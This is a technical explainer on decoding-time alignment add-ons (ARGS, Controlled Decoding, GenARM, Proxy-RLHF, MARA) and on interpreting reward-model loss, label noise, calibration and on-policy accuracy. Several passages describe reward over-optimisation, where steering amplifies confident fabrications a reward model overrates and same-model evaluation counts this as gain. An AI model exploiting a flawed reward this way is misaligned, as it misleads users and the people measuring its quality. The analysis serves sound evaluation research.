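# Using a Reward Model to Judge a Decoding-Time Alignment Add-On

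## Decoding-time add-ons and the reward models that score them

A decoding-time add-on is a component that changes the text a language model produces without changing the model's weights. Developers build them to steer a model towards responses that people prefer, and they commonly measure success with a reward model, a second network that assigns each response a single number. The usual alternative is to retrain the language model on human preferences, which takes far more computation and must be repeated whenever the preferences or the model change. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "generator improvement" methods, which update the weights, from "inference-time add-on" methods, which leave them frozen. Other authors call the add-on approach decoding-time, inference-time or test-time alignment.

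The simplest add-on is best-of-n. The language model writes n complete responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. More complex add-ons intervene while the language model is still writing the response.

### How a language model picks tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the prompt and the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from them at random. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold such as 0.95. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process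 repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

An add-on acts after the base model computes probabilities for the next token and before the decoder chooses one. The base model is "frozen", meaning that its weights are not updated while the add-on is built or run. Developers have often already fine-tuned this model on example responses, so some of the good behaviour in the output predates the add-on. A fair baseline is therefore the same fine-tuned model with the add-on switched off.

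### Preference pairs and reward models

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person or a model preferred. A common source is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. It has about 112,000 training pairs and 12,500 test pairs, all labeled by crowd workers.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts it to score the preferred response in each pair above the other. This loss depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every gap the same, so the scale has no natural zero. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) restates the result that such a shift also leaves the ideal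 steered model unchanged.

### The target that the designs share

A method that maximised reward alone could end up far from anything the base model would write, with incoherent text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore puts a price on distance. For each prompt, the goal is the output distribution with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The KL divergence is the average of log(steered probability / base probability) over responses drawn from the steered distribution. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. This objective has an exact solution:

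steered probability of a response = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of base probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible responses to the prompt. Dividing by Z makes the steered probabilities add up to one. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/β the reward strength.

They also give a small example of the formula. A base model has two possible answers to a political question, a left-leaning one with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user prefers the neutral answer, which has a reward of 2, while the left-leaning answer has a reward of 1. At β = 1, the left-leaning answer gets a weight of 0.9 × e ≈ 2.45 and the neutral answer gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z ≈ 3.19, gives probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23.

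The average reward has risen from 1.10 to 1.23. A developer could truthfully report that gain, even though the system still gives the answer the user likes less in more than three out of four cases. The base model gave the neutral answer odds of one to nine, and a reward gap of 1 at β = 1 multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7. Tripling the reward strength would multiply the original odds by e³, about 20, and raise the neutral answer's probability to 0.69. Wang and colleagues reach the same probability by setting the rewards to 0 and 3, and they warn that a large reward strength leads to degenerate text in practice.

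With two responses, Z is a one-line sum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 128 tokens, it has 32,000¹²⁸ terms. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats sampling from this kind of reward-tilted distribution as the central problem of test-time alignment, and one that can be computationally intractable without further information. Token-level add-ons therefore fall back on a local rule. For each candidate next token,

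score = log of base probability + w × reward of the text with that token added

where w is again a reward strength. Exponentiating and rescaling these scores gives base probability × exp(w × reward), which has the same form as the full target but is a different distribution. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out, the exact next-token probability requires a sum over all possible continuations, and token-level decoders do not compute it.

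### Four designs

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies the local rule most literally. It takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each to the current text, runs the reward model on all k extended texts, and adds w times each reward to the base model's score for that token. It then picks the token with the highest total, or samples one with probability proportional to its exponentiated total. Suppose one candidate has a log-probability of −0.5 and a reward of 1, and another has −1.5 and 2. At w = 0.5 the totals are 0 and −0.5, so the more probable token ranks first. At w = 1.5 they are 1 and 1.5, so the token with the higher reward ranks first.

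ARGS needs no training beyond the reward model, though the main base model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, was first fine-tuned on preferred responses. During decoding, ARGS runs the reward model k times for every token, with k set to ten in the main experiments. It also applies the reward model to fragments, although the model learned from complete responses, and Xu and colleagues blame this mismatch for inaccurate guidance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, keep the ordinary reward model but run it less often. Their base model generates text until its uncertainty about the next token jumps, which tends to mark the start of a new unit of meaning. The reward model scores the text only at that point, and a random test keeps or discards the whole segment. On HH-RLHF, reward scores on these segments ranked responses more accurately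 than scores on segments of fixed length.

Controlled Decoding replaces the reward model at decoding time with a value function, a network that predicts from a partial response the reward the finished response would receive if the base model wrote the rest. Mudgal and colleagues first train a reward model on preference pairs, then fit the value function to its scores by squared error. In one variant, the training target at every position is the final reward of a response sampled from the base model. In another, CD-Q, the target is the value function's own average prediction one token later, except at the end of the response, where it is the actual reward. The decoding rule is base probability × exp(λ × predicted reward), where λ is the reward strength.

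Even a perfect value function would not reproduce the full-response target, because it gives the average reward of the continuations, whereas the target depends on the average of exp(reward / β). For example, every continuation after token A might earn a reward of 1, while half of those after token B earn 0 and half earn 2. Both tokens have a value of 1, but at β = 1 the target weights A by e ≈ 2.7 and B by (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.2.

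The same value function can also choose between blocks of text. The base model samples several continuations of up to 32 tokens, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In the 2023 experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, this blockwise method improved substantially on the base model, while the token-by-token method improved on it only a little. Neither matched best-of-n. Three years later, Chittepu and colleagues also found that best-of-n was the strongest of the inference-time methods they tried.

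GenARM uses a different kind of reward model, a second language model whose reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens. It is trained on ordinary preference pairs with the same form of loss. Because each token has its own reward, the decoder needs only one pass through each network to compute the next-token probabilities: base probability × (reward model's probability)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one. Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward loses no generality for whole responses, because any reward function equals some log-probability plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. However, the decoder rescales at every token, so it only approximates the full-response target.

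In its own paper's timing test, GenARM generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS and 131 seconds for a method that drafts a continuation for each candidate token. A 7-billion-parameter reward model steered base models of up to 70 billion parameters. Here the token-level method did beat best-of-n, with n = 16, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts with automated comparisons. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the same next-token rule to models that answer questions about images.

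*Proxy-RLHF* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whose system is called MARA, both use a small network as an accept-or-reject controller. The base model proposes its most probable token, and the controller accepts or rejects it based on the base model's hidden state, the internal vector that the model computes as it processes the text. If the controller rejects the token, the base model proposes the next most probable one. MARA's controller has three layers and about 4 million parameters, for a base model of 8 billion.

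These controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system writes responses, a reward model scores each finished one, and training updates the controller to make the decisions that led to high scores more likely. The reward model does not run once training is over, so it affects decoding only through the controller's weights.

Under this scheme, a token's probability is the chance that the controller rejects every candidate before it, times the chance that the controller then accepts it. The base model's probabilities only set the order of the candidates, so a token with a very low base-model probability can become a likely choice. To guard against this, Proxy-RLHF forces acceptance once the average probability of the remaining candidates falls below a floor. MARA admits only candidates that survive top-k and nucleus truncation, and it subtracts a KL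 penalty from the reward during training, which makes its objective a token-by-token version of the shared target. The resulting interventions were fairly light in one test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where between 66% and 74% of accepted tokens were the base model's first candidate and over 95% were among its top three.

### Three curves that are easy to confuse

A falling reward-model loss means that the reward model agrees better with the labels on existing responses. The loss calculation uses no steered text, so the add-on doesn't affect it.

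Only add-ons trained with reinforcement learning produce a reward during training, which is the score of the responses they generate while their weights are changing. This reward can differ from the reward of the final system's output, even on the same prompts, because the training responses include exploratory choices that the finished system might not make, and the logged figure may also contain a KL penalty.

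Average reward on held-out prompts is the mean score of a finished system's responses to prompts kept out of training. It can be plotted against variables other than training time. Khanov and colleagues plot it against the reward weight w, with every network fixed.

The reward model's loss and the average reward can change independently. Adding 5 to every reward raises the average by 5 without changing the loss. Changing w also changes the average but not the loss, because the reward model has not been retrained.

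| Design | Reward-model loss | Reward during add-on training | Average reward on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Yes | None: there is nothing further to train | Yes, and a main result |
| Controlled Decoding | Yes, plus a separate squared-error loss for the value function | None: the value function learns from base-model or stored responses | Yes |
| GenARM | Yes, and it is also the add-on's own training loss | None: training uses fixed pairs and generates no text | Available to anyone who scores the outputs; the main comparisons use GPT-4 and AlpacaEval 2 |
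| Proxy-RLHF and MARA | Yes, from the reward model's own earlier training | Yes | Yes for Proxy-RLHF; available for MARA, whose main comparisons use preference rates |

The extra loss in Controlled Decoding is a squared error that measures how well the value function predicts the reward model's scores, not whether people would agree with those scores. The value function can also be less accurate than the reward model. On HH test pairs, the reward model of Mudgal and colleagues ranked 70.9% correctly, while the value functions that steered decoding ranked about 63% correctly. A good loss on the reward model therefore does not guarantee that the value function choosing the text will perform as well.

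In Proxy-RLHF, Zhu and colleagues report the average test-set reward after training on various amounts of data, from 500 prompts to 36,000. These are held-out measurements at successive stages of training, though the table could be misread as a training curve.

### Guide, judge and stand-in for people

A reward model acts as a guide when it influences which tokens are generated, either directly, as in ARGS, or through a value function or controller trained with it. It acts as a judge when it scores finished responses. It also acts as a stand-in for people when someone reads a higher score as better alignment, because that reading is valid only to the extent that people would prefer the higher-scoring text. Wang and colleagues describe the learned reward model as a proxy for the user's utility, meaning how much the user values a response.

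In the main ARGS experiments, the same reward model scores candidate tokens during decoding and then scores the generated text. Khanov and colleagues interpret a higher average reward as closer agreement with helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model matched the human label on 74.58% of validation pairs, so it disagreed on about one in four. Where it overrates some kind of text, the decoder shifts towards that text, and the evaluation counts the shift as an improvement because it uses the same model.

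Convenience explains most of the overlap. A team that has trained a reward model to guide decoding already has a scorer that fits the task and costs little to run on every test prompt. Outside judgement costs more, so teams use it on smaller samples. Khanov and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, compare responses on 300 prompts as a further proxy for human judgement. Scoring with the guiding reward model is also technically sound as a basic check, because the decoder is meant to raise that model's score, and a flat average would show that it doesn't work.

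Using the same reward to guide decoding and to score the outputs does no harm in one experiment. Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward so that their test metric would be free of noise and over-optimisation. Their goal was longer responses, so the score measured exactly what they wanted. A reward model trained on human preferences doesn't guarantee this. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the same team used a small reward model to train the value function and PaLM 2-L, a larger general-purpose language model, to compare the outputs. Xu and colleagues likewise used GPT-4 to compare GenARM with its rivals. Khanov and colleagues partly separated the two roles in a side experiment in *ARGS*, guiding some runs with a 125-million-parameter reward model and scoring all of them with a 350-million-parameter one. Both models were trained on the same preference dataset, so they may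 well share some errors.

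## Training the reward model and reading its loss

Developers track a reward model's training through its Bradley–Terry loss, and a falling loss curve is often the first evidence they offer for an add-on. A reader can compare the loss with a few fixed reference values to tell whether the model has learned something general, learned nothing, or memorised its training pairs.

### From a label to a loss

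The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score and assumes that the response with the higher score usually wins. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a labeller prefers A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is the logistic function σ applied to the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). It converts any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a gap of 1 gives A a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

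For a labelled pair, the model's probability for the recorded label is σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Training looks for the weights that make all the labels together as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Optimisers conventionally minimise, so the sum gets a minus sign, and dividing by the number of pairs gives

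loss = average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Khanov and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. Without it, the loss is never positive, and minimising it would teach the model to score rejected responses above preferred ones. Their trained model agrees with most validation labels, so the error is almost certainly only in the printed formula. Anyone who reimplements ARGS from that formula needs to restore the minus sign.

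| Reward gap (preferred minus rejected) | Probability given to the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.12 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| −1.12 | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The middle row is the most useful because it shows the loss of a model that cannot distinguish the two responses. Such a model gives every label a probability of one half, so its loss is log 2, or 0.693. A model whose loss starts near 0.70 and levels off at 0.68 has learned very little, even if the curve is smooth. The table also shows that a confident error raises the loss above 0.693 by far more than a confident correct prediction lowers it.

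### How low the loss can go

Some labels are wrong, which limits how low the average loss can go. Suppose that one response in every pair is truly better and that a random quarter of the labels favor the worse one. A model minimizes its average loss by giving the better response a probability of 0.75, which takes a reward gap of log 3, about 1.10. The loss is then 0.288 on three quarters of the pairs and 1.386 on the rest, for an average of about 0.56. More confidence raises the average. At a gap of 3, the loss is almost zero on each correct label but 3.05 on each flipped one, and the average is 0.80.

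No model can therefore average a loss below 0.56 on fresh pairs, except by luck. A model can get below that on its own training pairs by memorising each pair's label. The random flips follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them, which doesn't help it on any other text.

To use the floor, a developer needs an estimate of the noise, and estimates vary widely across datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 3.58% in HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. If the noise were uniform, the floors would be about 0.15, 0.67 and 0.69, the last of which is almost the same as the loss from guessing. However, the HH-RLHF figure cannot be a rate of purely random flips, because with 39% of labels flipped at random, no model could match more than about 61% of held-out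 labels, and several reward models match over 70%. Either the method flags too many labels, or many of the flagged labels follow a pattern that a model can learn.

*RLTHF* (2025) supports a lower figure. The researchers reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that differed from a model's judgments, then fine-tuned a language model directly on the pairs. The fine-tuned model beat the model they started from in 51.0% of comparisons when trained with the original labels, and in 55.7% when trained with the reversed ones. The reversal apparently corrected more labels than it made wrong, though some of the 25% were surely right already.

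Noise is also uneven. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a flip as dependent on the content of the pair, which makes sense, since people make more mistakes when two responses are close. If half the pairs are clean and labellers toss a coin on the other half, a quarter of the labels are still wrong, but the loss floor drops from 0.56 to 0.35. A training loss of 0.45 would indicate memorising if the noise were uniform, but could be legitimate here.

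Which labels are wrong also affects what the model learns. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. When the reversed pairs had the largest reward gaps, the smaller of Wu's two models still learned most of the signal, and it ranked 23% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. When the reversed pairs had the smallest gaps, it learned almost none of the signal and ranked 40% differently. Natural labelling errors are probably more like the second case.

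### Choosing where to stop

Because the floor is uncertain, developers get a more dependable warning of memorisation from validation pairs, which they keep out of training. Training loss and validation loss fall together while the model is learning general patterns. Once it starts to memorise, training loss keeps falling, but validation loss levels off and then rises.

During the first epoch, or full pass through the data, the training loss is close to a held-out measurement, because each pair is new to the model and training software normally records the loss on a batch before updating the weights on it. From the second epoch onwards, every pair is a repeat, and a sudden drop in the loss at the start of a new epoch is a typical sign of memorising. A plot that shows only training loss over several epochs is the least informative form of this evidence.

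Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, studied the problem under controlled conditions. They took prompts and responses from HH-RLHF and drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, even though the label noise exactly followed the Bradley–Terry model on which the loss is based. They note that Ouyang and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that reward models could generally train for only one epoch before test loss might rise.

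Zhu, Jordan and Jiao attribute the problem to thin coverage in the comparison data. In a small example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first with the second but only one of the first with the third. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the reward gap between the first two responses. The single comparison favours the third response over the first with probability 0.27. Whichever response it favours, the model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap in that direction, so if the label is wrong, full optimisation would rank the third response above the first by an infinite margin. Stopping early limits how far a rare comparison can push the rewards.

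More recent training runs are mostly short. Cohere, an AI company, reports in *Command A* (2025) that its reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. It therefore trained in two stages on different data, first for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. Wu trained for one epoch, as Khanov and colleagues had for ARGS. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained for two in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*.

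The number of epochs is a poor basis for comparing training runs. ARGS's single epoch over 112,000 pairs, in batches of 16, comes to about 7,000 updates, while the small reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained for five epochs of 359 steps, or 1,795 updates. Learning rates also differ. To compare runs, a reader needs the validation curve and the rule for picking a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, then plotted its loss on a separate test set, because the lowest point of a noisy validation curve tends to slightly understate the model's true loss.

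### When loss and accuracy part

Validation accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labelled as better. It usually improves as the loss falls, but it depends only on which response scores higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap between the scores.

If a reward model ranks 75 of 100 validation pairs correctly with a gap of 1 and 25 wrongly with a gap of −1, its accuracy is 75% and its loss is 0.56. If more training then moves the gap on 5 of the 25 errors to −6 and changes nothing else, accuracy stays at 75% but the loss rises to 0.80. That is worse than the 0.69 the model would get by scoring both responses in every pair equally.

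Whether accuracy or loss matters more depends on the add-on. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of complete responses, so the size of the reward gaps doesn't affect its choice. ARGS also uses the size of the reward, so a confident error by the reward model can override the base model when it was right. A developer who picks the most accurate checkpoint for a decoder like ARGS may get one that makes a few very large errors.

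Damage to a reward model can also show up in its reward gaps while its accuracy barely changes. Wu reversed random shares of the HH-RLHF training labels and tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. A model with 86 million parameters stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% of the labels reversed, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average reward gap was more sensitive, halving with 16% of the labels reversed for that model and with 33% reversed for a model with 2 billion parameters.

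The noise calculation explains most of this. If fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, the better response is still more likely to be labeled as preferred, so the ranking doesn't change. But the flips shrink the reward gap that minimizes the loss, which is about 2.2 when 10% of labels are flipped, 1.1 at 25% and 0.4 at 40%. A developer can see this by logging the average validation gap alongside accuracy and loss, although a small gap on its own could equally come from a short training run.

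### The growing scale of reward, and calibration

The loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the reward gap widens, but never reaches zero. It is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. Once the model ranks most of its training pairs correctly, it can therefore lower the training loss by multiplying every reward by a constant larger than one, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 1. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists this drift as a common failure of Bradley–Terry models and proposes a penalty that restrains the gaps.

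In a token-level add-on, the scale of the reward acts as a hidden setting, because multiplying all rewards by three changes the ARGS score just as multiplying w by three does. In the earlier two-token example, training the reward model until its rewards tripled, with w still at 0.5, would change the chosen token just as raising w to 1.5 did. A value of w tuned for one checkpoint therefore does not carry over to another, even if both have the same accuracy.

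Calibration shows whether the rewards are on the right scale. A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives one response a 75% chance of winning, that response wins about 75% of the time. To test this, developers group validation pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's prediction with the observed share of wins. A model with 75% accuracy and a reward gap of 3 on every pair is badly calibrated, because it always gives the higher-scoring response a 95% chance of winning. Dividing all its rewards by about 2.7 would fix the calibration without changing any rankings. Uniform scaling cannot fix a model that is overconfident about some kinds of text and underconfident about others.

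*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the test from pairs to sets of four. It uses RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has four candidate responses, one of them correct, and the model has to predict which is best. The paper evaluates all the Bradley–Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard but presents results only for the ten best calibrated, so the results don't show how well calibrated a typical model is.

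Some training methods try to reduce overconfidence by changing the labels. A hard label only marks which response is better, while a soft label gives a probability, such as 0.9, that it is better. The ideal reward gap is infinite for a hard label, about 6.9 for a label of 0.999, and zero for a label of 0.5. Cohere uses 0.999 for the pairs it trusts most and 0.5 for the ties it trusts most. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao start with hard labels and, after every epoch, move each one part of the way towards the model's own prediction. In their experiments, the test loss kept falling where ordinary training had begun to overfit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains directly on labellers' judgements of how strongly they prefer a response, and reports better calibration and less confident predictions on subtle pairs.

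Soft labels also change the reference points for the loss. The loss on a tied pair is never below 0.693, so a dataset with many ties has a high loss even when the model is perfect. Loss curves from hard-label and soft-label training therefore can't be compared directly.

### Validation accuracy in context

Zhu and colleagues, in *Proxy-RLHF*, scored their outputs with an existing model, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward, which they describe as trained on HH-RLHF and 62.03% accurate on the test set. That accuracy looks very low on a scale from 50% to 100%, and even the ARGS reward model's 74.58% looks mediocre.

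| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF labels |
|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues, ARGS | 74.58% |
| Mudgal and colleagues, Controlled Decoding | 70.9% |
| Berdoz and colleagues, full training data | 70.2% |
| Berdoz and colleagues, a tenth of the data | 62.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Proxy-RLHF | 62.03% |

These teams used different splits and filters, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the larger pattern is still informative. The Proxy-RLHF judge performs about as well as a model trained on only a tenth of the data, and the ARGS model is at the top of the range.

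People do not agree with these labels much more often. According to Wu, the dataset's creators measured 63% agreement between their own researchers and the crowd workers. When Wu had 50 online participants compare HH-RLHF responses, their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

A model can match the labels more often than a person does because errors in both the person's choice and the recorded label lower their agreement. Suppose that researchers and crowd workers each pick the truly better response with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement of 63% implies a p of about 0.755. Even a reward model that always picked the better response would match only about 75.5% of such labels. The earlier assumption that one label in four is flipped is therefore reasonable for HH-RLHF.

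Under these assumptions, an accuracy of 62.03% against the labels corresponds to picking the truly better response about 74% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the ARGS model 98%, which is implausibly high. Some labelling errors probably come from habits that labellers share and a model can learn. A preference for longer responses may be one of them. In Wu's experiment, even the model trained on unaltered labels gave somewhat higher rewards to longer responses, with a correlation of 0.16. A reward model that learns such a habit becomes more accurate on the validation labels without getting better at picking the responses people would prefer on reflection.

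Accuracy figures from different datasets are not comparable. Berdoz and colleagues used the same training recipe on three datasets and reached 70.2% on HH-RLHF, 76.2% on UltraFeedback and 92.3% on Argilla's chat preference data. Cohere's model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, but that score is weak evidence of how the model would do on HH-RLHF. A developer who quotes a validation accuracy should name the dataset and, where possible, report how often people agree with each other on the same pairs.

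### From the loss to the add-on

A falling validation loss shows that the reward model has learned to predict the labels it was given, which is of limited use if those labels are systematically wrong. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. A reward model could fit the faulty labels while its training and validation losses both fell normally, because both sets of pairs came from the same source.

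The loss includes no steered text, so measuring how well the reward model ranks the add-on's outputs requires a separate test. Small improvements in loss also do not predict how safely a developer can optimise against the model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, several 44-million-parameter reward models had slightly different validation losses. The one with the highest loss was not over-optimised under best-of-n selection, but others with lower losses were. Because the differences in loss were small, this result does not excuse a bad reward model, but it is a reason not to treat a slightly lower loss as evidence of a better one.

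GenARM is a partial exception because its reward model is the add-on. When the loss falls, the network that will steer decoding has become better at separating preferred from rejected responses. In ARGS and Controlled Decoding, there is always a further step between training the reward model and steering the output.

The loss still leaves most of GenARM's behaviour untested, because it constrains only the sum of a response's token rewards, whereas the decoder uses each token's reward separately. Suppose two networks both give a preferred two-token response a total reward of −3 and the rejected response −5, so both have a loss of 0.13 on this pair. One splits the −3 evenly between the tokens, and the other gives −0.1 to the first token and −2.9 to the second. At a reward strength of 1, the first network multiplies the base model's probability for the opening token by 0.22 and the second multiplies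 it by 0.90, before rescaling. Xu and colleagues show token rewards for only one prompt, with one harmless and one harmful answer. The results are encouraging, since words such as "respect" and "kind" receive high rewards and "cruel" a low one.

GenARM's loss also does not include the base model or the reward strength used in decoding. The same trained network can steer a 7-billion-parameter model at low reward strength or a 70-billion-parameter model at high reward strength, and its training curve is identical in both cases.

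Berdoz and colleagues directly measured how such training affects the finished output. Their add-on also gets its token rewards from a language model trained on preference pairs. The reward for a token is the log of the ratio between the model's probability for that token after preference training and its probability before, and the training loss has the Bradley–Terry form. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for several epochs and scored the steered text with a separate reward model. The score dropped sharply after the first epoch and then levelled off, so the extra passes over the preference pairs made the add-on worse by that measure.

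## Testing the reward model on the text the add-on will produce

Validation accuracy measures how well a reward model performs on the responses in a preference dataset, but an add-on applies the model to different text. The finished responses it scores come from the steered base model, and token-level decoders such as ARGS also score unfinished responses. The reward model can be less accurate on both kinds of text, and testing it on validation pairs from the original dataset will not detect the drop.

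### How steering changes the test

Responses are on-policy if they come from the system under study, and off-policy otherwise. On-policy accuracy is the share of pairs of on-policy responses that the reward model ranks correctly.

Steering can make a rare reward-model error common. Suppose that 1% of the base model's responses to a prompt are confident fabrications, that the reward model scores them 4 points above all the others, and that people would rank them last. Only about 2% of random pairs from the base model contain one fabrication and one ordinary response, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. At β = 1, the steering target multiplies the relative weight of the fabrications by e⁴ ≈ 55, which raises their share of the output from 1% to 36%. About 46% of random pairs then contain one response of each kind, and the reward model ranks all of these pairs wrongly.

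Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how far the two accuracies can differ. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as a stand-in for human judgement so they could label any text cheaply. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and trained five reward models from it, each on a different mix of pairs of the Pythia model's own responses and pairs from UltraFeedback.

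| Share of training prompts with on-policy pairs | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The last row represents a developer who trains a reward model on a public dataset. Of the five models, this one is the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the text it is supposed to guide. Harder pairs probably explain some of the 17-point drop, since two responses from one language model tend to be closer in quality than two from different models. They can't explain all of it, because the reward model in the first row reached 66.0% on the same on-policy pairs.

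In the middle row, using on-policy pairs for half the prompts gave about three quarters of the possible on-policy gain and lowered the UltraFeedback result by only 0.4 points. However, these on-policy responses came from the Pythia model before any optimisation. Text from a strongly steered system is further from the training data, so accuracy on it could be even lower.

### Scoring unfinished responses

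The Bradley–Terry loss compares complete responses and does not directly constrain the score of a first word or a first half, so scores for partial responses can mislead a decoder. For example, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the base model is equally likely to begin with "Yes" or "It".

| Text | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Yes, that is fine." | 0 |
| "It depends on the tablet, so ask a pharmacist." | 2 |
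| "Yes" | 1 |
| "It" | −1 |

The reward model ranks the complete responses correctly, with a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13. At w = 1, however, a decoder that samples from the token scores starts with "Yes" 88% of the time, and a greedy decoder always does. Changing the two prefix scores would not change the loss. The mistake is unsurprising because the reward model receives a fragment in the same form as a complete response, and "Yes" is a passable answer but "It" is not.

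Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise the loss on complete responses while giving prefixes any scores. In their extreme case, every prefix scores 0 and the last token receives the whole reward. Reward-guided decoding then matches the base model at every position except the last.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but trained networks may behave better. A network computes all its scores with the same weights, and a response that is three-quarters written shares most of its features with the finished one. While developing their segment-based decoder, Li and colleagues found on HH-RLHF that the correlation between a prefix's reward and the full response's reward grew as the prefix got longer, and was higher when the prefix ended at a natural boundary in meaning. Some of that correlation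 may come from prompts whose responses all score high or all score low, but a decoder needs a score that separates candidate continuations of the same prompt.

Their tests also suggest that complete units of text help. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, GPT-4 rated the outputs 7.80 out of 10 when text was cut at full stops, compared with 7.66 when cuts were based on the base model's uncertainty. Cutting at full stops required about 55% more calls to the base model.

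Longer prefixes also received higher rewards on average. This does not affect ARGS, which compares candidates of equal length, but a decoder with a fixed acceptance threshold would reject good openings because they are short. Li and colleagues therefore raise their threshold as the response grows.

### Training a reward model to score prefixes

One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and gave the two prefixes the label of the full pair. With unlimited data, the reward gap between two prefixes reflects how often responses that begin with one are preferred to responses that begin with the other.

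The benefit in their 2024 experiments depended on the task. They scored outputs with a separate reward model trained on complete responses. When GPT2-large, a small, older language model, summarized Reddit posts, average reward rose from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.06 with the prefix-trained model and the same greedy decoding. On HH-RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, both methods averaged −0.97.

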